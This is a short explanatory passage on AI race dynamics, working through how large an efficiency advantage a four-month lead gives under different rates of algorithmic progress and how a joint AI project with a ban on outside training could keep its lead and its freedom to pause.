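The advantage from a four-month lead depends on how fast AI improves. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year (an invented rate), the leader would be about 1.4 times as efficient as a rival four months behind, which the rival could overcome with more chips. Forethought considers a scenario in which American leaders believe that efficiency might improve 100,000-fold within a year. At that speed, a four-month lead would make the leader about 46 times as efficient. MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to keep seeing AI as a very important technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, than to expect such fast progress. That is a guess about what politicians will believe, and actual progress could be faster or slower than they expect.

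The evidence of close competition also comes from a market where many companies are free to train advanced models. A joint project with a ban on outside training would remove most of those competitors, so its lead could last even if progress were slow. Members could keep withdrawal a realistic option by letting a departing state resume its own training. But that would give the project a possible rival and reduce its freedom to pause, which was a main reason for creating it.
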